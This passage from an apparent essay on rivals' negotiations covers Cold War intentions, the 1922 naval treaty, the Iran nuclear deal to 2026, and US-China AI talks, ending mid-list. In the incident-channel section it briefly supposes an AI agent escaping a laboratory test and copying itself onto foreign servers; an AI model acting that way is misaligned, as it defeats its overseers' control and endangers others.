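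The doubters reasonably argued that an expansionist with more tanks than it needed and an economy in trouble might also have cut its army to save money. In 1988, the withdrawal of troops by 1991 was still only a promise, although inspectors and satellites could check it later. But almost no evidence could have disproved the suspicion about NATO, since a larger cut would have made an even better trick. In 1989 Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army, whereas earlier Soviet leaders had sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. This was harder to explain away, because an expansionist would hardly have given up an empire to win a better reputation.

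### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Different people in one government may also judge a rival by different evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) compares how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's long-term intentions in three cases: British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

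She tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. The first is that they look at costly actions other than arms decisions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. The second is that they look at military strength and changes in it. The third, her own, is that they notice what their expectations and their jobs lead them to notice. She found strong support for the third and mixed support for the other two. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence services concentrated on counting weapons, which they had spent years learning to do.

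Yarhi-Milo also expected a leader's prior view to affect which signals the leader took seriously. Leaders who already distrusted an adversary could dismiss a costly concession as a trick or a response to economic trouble, while paying close attention to anything hostile. In the tank calculation, A revised its estimate whatever it had believed before, but a real leader may not revise it at all. A government that signals goodwill therefore can't count on the calculated effect.

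Her study leaves open whether the leaders judged correctly, and two of her cases suggest that personal impressions can be right or wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler could be relied on to keep his word. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev over several summits, and events mostly proved him right. Face-to-face talks are central to Fisher and Ury's method, and these findings suggest that such talks will persuade leaders more than they should. A government that wants its rival to believe it would do well to offer both personal assurances and changes in its military forces, because a friendly summit may convince a president but not analysts who judge by military strength.

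### When motives change

Even an accurate judgment of a rival's motives applies only to its current leaders. Jervis stressed that leaders content with the status quo can't bind their successors, or even themselves. "Minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power," he wrote, and new opportunities can arise. Gorbachev lost power in December 1991, three years after his speech. A later government in Moscow annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Americans who decided in 1988 that Gorbachev wanted security rather than conquest were probably right, but they learned little from this about Russia a generation later.

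A state's behavior can change because its opportunities have changed, even if its aims have not. Yarhi-Milo distinguishes expansionist states from opportunistic ones, which would like more power but won't pursue it when they expect heavy losses. An opportunistic government behaves peacefully while its rival is strong, and may keep every agreement it signs until the rival weakens.

The commitment problem is worst when one side is growing stronger, because even a rising state that sincerely wants peace may want more once it has the power to take it. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, notes that scholars widely regard this problem as a key reason declining states start preventive wars. Better knowledge of the rising state's present interests would not solve the problem.

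A rival's motives can also change for the better. Sadat went to Jerusalem to offer peace four years after his surprise attack on Israel. An Israeli government that treated his hostility as permanent would have missed the chance for peace.

The treaty that followed has outlasted Sadat. Egyptian Islamists assassinated him in October 1981, but Israel still completed its withdrawal from the Sinai the following April. In 2012 Egypt elected a president from the Muslim Brotherhood, which had opposed the treaty, and he left it in place during his year in office. American aid gave every Egyptian government a reason to keep the peace, but Israel could also rely on the treaty's tank limits and inspections to give it warning if Egypt's intentions changed.

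## Agreements about relative strength: warships in 1922 and Iran's enrichment in 2015

The Sinai zones limited where Egypt could station its tanks but did not limit the size of its army. Rivals have sometimes gone further and bargained over how strong each may be. In 1922 five naval powers fixed the size of their battle fleets in proportion to one another. In 2015 Iran and six other governments agreed on how close Iran could come to being able to make a nuclear weapon. Both agreements held for some years and then collapsed.

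### Ten to six at Washington

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that strained their budgets, and Japan spent nearly a third of its budget on its navy in 1921. The United States called a conference in Washington that November because of tensions over China, Japan's growing naval power and fear of an arms race, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. On the first day Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, offered to scrap thirty American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan scrapped ships too. He proposed that the American, British and Japanese fleets then stay in the ratio 10:10:6, which he said matched their existing strength.

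Japan demanded a tonnage ratio of 10:7 with the United States instead of 10:6. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength to win. The Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's tonnage at 10:7, just below that threshold, and 1.67 times at 10:6. Japan's position was 70% of American tonnage, and its interest was being able to beat an American fleet that came to its side of the Pacific.

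The treaty gave Japan 60%. These are its ceilings on capital ships, from HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924):

| Power | Ceiling in tons | Share of the American ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

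The 70% ratio Japan demanded would have allowed it 367,500 tons, 52,500 more than it got. That difference equals one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

Hughes had proposed existing strength as an objective criterion, but the American and Japanese delegations disagreed about how to measure it. The Americans gave partial credit for unfinished ships, while the Japanese wanted to count only finished ones, which improved their share. The main dispute was over the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping as unfinished but Japan insisted was complete. Japan kept it. In return, the treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. The negotiators also raised Hughes's original ceilings of 500,000 and 300,000 tons by 5% each, which left the ratio unchanged.

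### What the freeze was worth to Japan

Japan accepted 60% on condition that the powers stop fortifying their islands in the western Pacific. Article XIX froze bases and fortifications there as they stood on the day of signing. It barred new bases, better repair facilities and stronger coastal defences, and allowed only the replacement of worn-out equipment. For the United States this covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands, but not Hawaii. For Britain it covered Hong Kong and its Pacific islands east of 110° east, so Britain could still fortify Singapore, which lies west of that line. Japan accepted the same freeze on Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups.

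The freeze mattered because battleships depend on docks, fuel and repairs. Naval planners of the time often assumed that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every 1,000 nautical miles between it and its base. Guam is about 1,350 nautical miles from Yokohama and Hawaii about 3,400. Applying the rule to the treaty's tonnages gives a rough idea of the trade:

| Terms | American strength near Japan | Japanese strength | American advantage |
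|---|---|---|---|
| Japan gets 70%, and the US builds a base on Guam | 454,000 | 367,500 | 1.24 to 1 |
| Japan gets 60%, and the US builds a base on Guam | 454,000 | 315,000 | 1.44 to 1 |
| Japan gets 60%, and the US has no major base west of Hawaii | 346,500 | 315,000 | 1.10 to 1 |

By this rule, Japan was safer with 60% and the freeze than with 70% and an American base on Guam. The rule is crude, and it probably understates the difference, because a damaged American battleship would have had to return to Hawaii for repairs.

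The Americans gave up little by accepting the freeze, since Congress had shown little willingness to pay for large fortifications in Guam or the Philippines. This was the same kind of trade as the Sinai settlement, with the United States getting the warship ratio it wanted and Japan getting limits on American bases in the Pacific.

Japan's prospects without a deal also explain why it accepted a lower number than its rival. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, believed that Japan could not win a building race against American industry. Without a treaty, Japan might well have fallen below 60%. Under Grieco's acceptance range, rivals worried about relative gains sign only deals with near-equal gains, measured against what each side expects without a deal. Compared with losing a building race, Japan gained from an unequal ratio.

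### Reading Tokyo's telegrams

Hughes learned some of this from a secret American codebreaking office in New York, run by Herbert Yardley, which was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. On 28 November 1921 the Japanese government told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and to try for 70%, then 65%. If both failed, they could accept 60%, provided that they got a guarantee about Pacific defences. The telegram gave Hughes both Japan's reservation point and the interest behind its demand.

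Kato raised the fortifications a few days later, so the Americans would have learned of that interest anyway, but they would not have learned that Tokyo was prepared to accept 60%. If Kato had told them so on the first day, he would have lost his only means of getting 65%, and he might have had trouble getting the freeze as well. His silence was sensible, and it failed only because the Americans were reading his telegrams.

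Yardley later took much of the credit for the result. But Hughes had insisted on 60% from the start and might have held out without the telegrams. Yardley published the story in a 1931 memoir, which sold widely in Japan. Naval officers there who already thought the Americans had cheated them in 1922 saw the book as good evidence.

### Cruisers, carriers and the end of the ratio

The treaty capped total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers. For other warships, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Articles XI and XII limited each ship to 10,000 tons and its guns to 8-inch calibre, but did not limit how many a country could build. The caps gave each navy a reason to compete in the kinds of strength they didn't cover, and several built fleets of cruisers as close to 10,000 tons as they could, with some ships exceeding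 the limit.

The carrier clause had a similar effect. Carriers were so new that the treaty classed all existing ones as experimental. It let each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

A conference on cruisers in Geneva failed in 1927. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and its first article suspended the building of replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan again asked for 70%. It got almost that across the smaller warships combined, but only 60% in the largest cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms over the objections of the navy's general staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and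 he died of the wound the next year.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates now demanded equality with the United States and Britain. Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty in 1936 without Japan. They noted in the preamble that the earlier treaties were about to expire, as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* records.

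Neither side had misread the other in 1922, but Japan's interests later changed, largely because different people came to define them. Kato died in 1923, and officers who had opposed his bargain gradually took control of the navy. The army occupied Manchuria in 1931, and a government that meant to expand in China had more use for a fleet that could keep the Americans away altogether. The military balance was also about to move against Japan. Japan had built nearly up to its treaty ceilings while the United States had not, so the actual ratio of Japanese to American strength had risen well above 60%. In March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits, which would push the ratio back down.

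Leaving the treaty was a poor choice for Japan even if its navy cared only about relative strength, because it had restrained the United States, the stronger shipbuilder, more than Japan. In 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the American fleet, which Japan could not match.

### Turning "no enrichment" into one year

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. A *centrifuge* spins uranium gas so that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs use about 90%. The same centrifuges can make both, so enrichment is an example of Jervis's problem that offensive and defensive preparations look alike.

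For years the United States insisted that Iran must not enrich uranium at all, while Iran insisted that it had a right to, which left no intermediate number to agree on. Publicly, neither position has softened much. Dawn's *Tehran rules out IAEA access to bombed nuclear sites without deal* reports that Tehran still called its right "undeniable" in 2025, and JNS's *Iran rejects US offer of nuclear talks* reports that an American diplomat told the Security Council that "there can be no enrichment inside of Iran".

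The negotiators of the 2015 agreement replaced the question with one that could be answered with a number, which was how long Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb if it decided to. This is called *breakout time*. The American interest was having enough warning to respond, and Iran could provide that without giving up enrichment. Before the talks, Washington estimated breakout time at two to three months. According to a White House summary, the April 2015 framework would raise it to at least one year and keep it there for at least ten years.

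The deal with Iran relied mainly on three limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal*, Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium for the first ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, down from about 10,000 kg. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would monitor the spare centrifuges in storage.

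A rough calculation shows how these limits put Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. A bomb takes about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units, and an early Iranian centrifuge did about 0.8 of a unit a year. Producing the 25 kg takes about 4,800 units from natural uranium but only about 1,300 from uranium already enriched to 3.5%, because most of the work goes into reaching 3.5%.

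| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Work they can do in a year | 8,000 units | 4,050 units |
| Work needed for one bomb | 1,300 units, starting from the large stockpile | 3,850 units, starting mostly from natural uranium |
| Time needed | about 2 months | about 11 months |

Neither cut alone would have lengthened breakout to a year. It would have taken about four months with half the centrifuges and the old stockpile, and about six with all the centrifuges and the small stockpile. The negotiators could therefore trade one limit against the other, and Iran could keep thousands of centrifuges running because it agreed to ship nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. Iranian leaders could tell their public that they had kept their right to enrich, and President Obama could tell Congress that Iran was a year from a bomb.

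But breakout time covers only material made in plants that inspectors know about. It leaves out hidden plants and the months of work needed to turn uranium into a usable weapon. The value of a limit on centrifuges also depends on how good the centrifuges are, and the agreement let Iran continue research on better models. BICOM, a British pro-Israel group, objected in 2015 that most of the restrictions would expire after ten to fifteen years, after which breakout time could fall virtually to zero. Obama conceded that it would shrink almost to nothing in the final years.

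### The commitment problem

BICOM's objection would hold even if Iran kept every promise, because of the commitment problem. Fearon showed in a 1995 article how two states can end up in a war that both would rather avoid because the rising state cannot make a believable promise.

Suppose A and B dispute territory that yields 50 points this year and 50 next year. In a war, each side loses 10 points, and the winner keeps the territory for good. A has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only 30% next year, because B is growing.

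1. If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 points, and B expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.
2. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful division that gave A 70 points over the two years and B 30.
3. Next year, A could expect only 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5 points from a war, so B will have no reason to leave it more than 5.
4. B can offer A at most 50 points this year. Peace is then worth at most 50 + 5 = 55 points to A, which is less than the 60 it expects from war, so A attacks.

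Negotiators can use Fisher and Ury's method to find the division in step 2, but the method can't make B deliver next year's share, however sincere B is today. If A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, next year would be worth 15 points to A, peace would be worth up to 65, and A would have no need for war. So the size and speed of the shift in relative strength matter a lot, and a negotiator who can't make promises more believable may still be able to slow the shift.

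The Washington treaty did this well while it lasted. The powers had to finish scrapping most of the condemned ships within eighteen months. A navy that changed its mind needed about three years to build a battleship, in shipyards that foreign attachés and newspapers could watch, so nobody had to rely much on anyone's word. Once the limits lapsed, Japan was in A's position. In 1941 its planners estimated that their fleet, then about 70% as strong as the American one, would fall to about 50% by 1943 and 30% by 1944. An American oil embargo added to the pressure, and Japan's leaders chose to fight while they still had a chance.

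Fearon pointed out that the problem also arises when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. A state that hands over a fortress is less able to resist the next demand. Iran's enriched uranium is also a source of strength, which explains much of Tehran's reluctance to give it up first.

Supporters of the 2015 deal had a reasonable answer to its critics. They argued that the shift in relative strength would be slow, that inspections would continue after the main limits ended, and that the United States could still use force in 2030, with better knowledge of Iran's plants. Bombing would delay the programme but give Iran more reason to want a weapon. Their argument depended on both governments staying in the agreement until 2030.

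### From the American withdrawal to the war

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran's conduct under the deal had not changed, but Trump defined the American interest more broadly than his predecessor had. He could leave by signing an order because the Senate had never approved the agreement as a treaty.

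Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then broke them one after another. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 810 of the other 993 atoms to reach 3.67%, 988 to reach 60%, and 992 to reach 90%. Nearly all the work has therefore been done on a stock of 60% material, and 440 kg would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Critics had feared that breakout time would shrink when the limits expired, and the withdrawal made it shrink sooner.

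During talks on reviving the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later U.S. president would leave the deal again. President Biden couldn't give one. Here the commitment problem was on the American side, and it came from elections rather than a shift in military strength.

New talks began in April 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September, the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted came back into force, according to Davenport's *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* (2025).

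In February 2026 the two governments tried again. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that American negotiators demanded that Iran dismantle its three main sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept terms that would never expire. Iran refused permanent limits and offered, among other things, to pause enrichment for some years or hold it to 1.5%. The United States and Israel attacked two days after the talks of 26 February.

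Misreading may have played a part here. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, mischaracterised Iran's positions, and that this probably led Trump to conclude that Tehran wasn't serious. By its account, Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years, then enrich only enough to fuel planned research reactors, accumulate no enriched gas and accept broad inspections. The association favours negotiated limits and knew the proposal only from officials' descriptions, though it had recordings of Witkoff's briefings. Even a well-briefed envoy would have faced a disagreement over whether the limits should ever end.

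### A deal in numbers without a guarantee

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out its terms. Iran reaffirmed that it would never seek nuclear weapons, and the two governments agreed that Iran's enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. The United States pledged to lift all its sanctions. The two governments left enrichment itself to a final deal, to be negotiated within 60 days. Fighting resumed about two weeks after the signing.

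Both sides had again started to express their demands as numbers. By May, Trump had moved from a permanent ban to a 20-year suspension, according to Weiss (2026) in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*. In June he suggested that 15 years would be enough, while Iran wanted fewer. In November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, reported that Washington had accepted enrichment to 3.67% on Iranian soil, the same level as in 2015. Iran's foreign ministry denied that it was discussing any nuclear details, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), so the Al Arabiya report is weak evidence. Still, negotiators can close a gap like the one between 15 years and a shorter suspension.

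The gap over guarantees is harder to close. Washington wants a written promise that Iran will eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what the point of an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes". Mohammad-Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, was blunter earlier in the year, writing in a post quoted by the Jerusalem Post that the winner of any agreement is the one "better prepared for war from the day after". He was partly playing to an audience at home, but Iran had been attacked twice during talks, so a written promise would do little to reassure its government.

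Steps that take time to undo may do more than promises. Diluting uranium is one, since Iran would have to enrich it again and inspectors could see it doing so. But this leaves Iran exposed, because the United States can restore sanctions much faster than Iran can rebuild a stockpile. The first American concession in June, a licence for Iran to sell oil, was due to expire on 21 August. Staged exchanges would reduce the risk, as they did in the Sinai, if each stage gave Iran something that Washington couldn't quickly take back. That is hard to design when the concession is access to banks and oil markets. This difficulty may partly explain why the head of Iran's security council insisted in November that the uranium would not leave the country, as reported in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

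A limit on breakout time, measured in months, also needs a starting figure, and nobody outside Iran has one any more. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025 or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is, according to a confidential report seen by Reuters. The negotiators of 2015 could calculate breakout time because inspectors had counted the centrifuges and weighed the uranium. Negotiators now would first have to agree on an inventory, and Iran has a reason to delay that, since uncertainty about the stockpile may be its best remaining deterrent.

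By early December both governments had hardened their positions. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* quotes the head of Iran's security council, Mohsen Rezaei, as saying the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil trade, would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, with "No exceptions. No discounts." Trump said he no longer needed a deal because the American naval blockade of Iran was enough. Either man may have been bluffing. If neither was, each thought he would do better without an agreement than with any the other would sign, and discussing their interests more carefully would not have produced one.

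## What Washington and Beijing demand on AI, and what they have agreed

American and Chinese leaders say they want to keep talking about AI, whereas by December 2026 American and Iranian leaders were each claiming that they could do without a deal. In September, the American and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI. It is led by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, who also lead the two countries' trade talks.

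### The positions and the reasons for them

The table gives three positions for each government. The third column lists the interests and fears that officials or close analysts have named, and the last column is inference.

| Government | Position | Interest or fear that officials or analysts have named | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | America must stay ahead of China in AI | Defence against attacks that use Chinese AI models | Being stronger than China may be a goal in itself |
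| US | China may not buy the best AI chips or rent them abroad | Keeping the lead; theft of American AI | Slowing China's military use of AI |
| US | No "globalist regulation" of AI | Rules could destroy the technology's potential and its market value | Fear that joint rules would bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones |
| China | Washington must stop restricting chips and computing power | The restrictions hold back China's AI; Beijing wants time and room to develop | Fear of depending on a rival's permission |
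| China | The UN should have the central role in governing AI | A fairer system of governance | Washington has less influence in the UN than over standards it writes with allies |
| China | AI must stay under human control | AI should benefit people | The Communist Party also wants control over AI at home |

Bessent and Trump give different reasons for wanting the United States to lead in AI. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent claimed that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Trump telling reporters that day, "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". Bessent treats the lead as a means of defence, so better protection against cyberattacks might replace part of it.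 Trump spoke of winning as the goal, and no safeguard China could offer would replace that.

American officials also fear theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Chip controls can't stop such thefts, but they can limit what a thief does with a stolen model, because running one for many users takes a lot of chips.

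Trump seems to object mainly to AI rules that other governments would write. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but after the November summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) reports that he had discussed American-led coordination of AI standards with the heads of the leading companies at a G7 meeting in June.

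Chinese officials complain that the chip controls are meant to hold their country back. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds an interest that Beijing doesn't advertise. It interprets Xi's conduct at the May summit as aimed at "buying more time and strategic space" and at heading off new tariffs and export controls while China's economy was in difficulty. This fits Beijing's insistence on stable relations, but it is an outsiders' interpretation.

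Xi also objects to the idea of a winner. At the White House on 24 September, he described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He added that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. A government that is behind has reason to dislike talk of winning, so his remark is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

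Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that a central role for the UN would help create a fairer system of AI governance (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). He also called the talks with Washington an "important pathway", so Beijing does not treat a UN role as a condition for talking to the Americans directly.

Both governments refuse to slow down AI development. According to Guancha, the Trump administration rejected American AI companies' calls for a slowdown. China's foreign ministry rejected the same calls in September and warned against "spreading panic".

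### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. China has kept both positions.

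Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments used the same words for this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was narrow and had no means of verification, and neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to charter boards on trade and investment. A Fudan University (2026) commentary published ten days later credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic talks. However, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, called the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain.

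The New York round in September produced something more definite. Beforehand, Bessent said he was willing to discuss the risks both countries faced and expected the talks to cover both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 20 September, at the start of four days of trade talks. Bessent called the New York meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)).

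China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) lists what the two delegations agreed on AI:

- He and Bessent would lead an AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations.
- The dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, and the New York talks counted as its first session.
- The next session would take place by the end of November.
- The two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

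### One agreement, two accounts

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit, and each government then published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) is the Chinese list. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the White House's list almost word for word. The two match on the substance of the AI dialogue but differ in some other respects:

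| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | "AI" throughout; no agreement on a name |
| The dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
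| Where the dialogue belongs | Under the heading of making the world safer for Americans | Within the trade consultations, according to the commerce ministry |

Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint, it said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could keep discussing the matter as the technology developed. This was a polite way for China to keep its own term without contradicting Trump in public.

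The name could matter if the governments ever have to decide what their agreements cover. "Super intelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, which may not exist yet. The White House uses the term for "the applicable emerging technologies", which it does not define. If a Chinese company's ordinary chatbot helped a criminal attack an American hospital, the Chinese term would clearly cover it. The American term would cover it only if Washington still used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as it does now.

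The choice of officials will probably matter sooner. The Geneva delegations were made up of security and foreign-policy officials, while the new dialogue is run by the people who negotiate tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. According to Guancha, a senior American official told Axios that this made sense because Bessent and Greer already handle most China policy. Negotiators who can discuss chips and AI risks together have more to trade, but the AI talks could also stop if the trade talks break down. Separately, the two militaries are working on a memorandum about crisis communication, which they will conclude "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese list.

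The two governments agreed on one phrase but read it differently. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit described a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". In September both lists had "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said fairness means rejecting zero-sum contests and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which appeared in a supplement of Chinese state media. By that definition, which Bessent has never accepted, the American policy of staying ahead is unfair. Each side can quote the text in its own favour, as with Article VI of the Egypt–Israel treaty.

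### The incident channel

The two governments have published little about the incident channel beyond their agreement to it. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said it was meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He described the two countries as still setting it up.

Washington and Beijing have not defined a serious incident. An AI agent that broke out of a test at an American laboratory and copied itself onto servers in Shanghai would surely count. An agent that breaks out but does no damage abroad and a model that the laboratory suspects a foreign spy has stolen are harder cases. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that officials also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. So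 neither government yet knows what the other is obliged to do, and either could stay silent and claim that an incident wasn't serious enough to report.

Bessent has suggested topics for future talks that would help fill these gaps. According to Yeni Şafak, they include how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Beijing has not published a list of its own. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the September summit produced no major breakthrough but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That seems a fair estimate of the channel's value so far.

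### A speech, a chip rule and a summit

Bessent gave his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before Trump and Xi met again. He wanted the two countries to have "no illusions" about their differences. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our interests will not always coincide." He made no commitment to slow AI development. In September Trump had been reluctant even to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

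On 16 November, six days after the speech and three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Renting had let them get round the export controls, because a company in Beijing could train a model on chips in another country without importing any. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that "remote access has been curtailed".

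The best chip China can still buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, which requires a licence. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while trying to build their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, lifting the controls would meet only part of China's interest. A government that mainly wanted chips would presumably buy the ones on offer, but China may also fear depending on American suppliers, since Washington could change the licences at any time. Alternatively, the buyers may be holding out for better chips, and Bessent had a reason to suggest that the controls were working.

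Bessent doesn't run the department that issued the rule. He had talked of differences over chip restrictions between the Treasury and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after a spying scandal around Nvidia. On 20 November he played them down, saying everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. Chinese negotiators who want the rule changed have to persuade Trump or at least two of his cabinet members, because Bessent, their regular counterpart, controls only part of what they are asking for.

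Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Ng, Trump promised Xi in his opening remarks that their countries would stay out of trouble while the two of them held power. The promise was friendly, but it also illustrates the commitment problem, because it covers only their time in power and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

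### Did they agree on military AI?

The most striking claim about the Shenzhen meeting came the next day. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and he put it in three ways:

1. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
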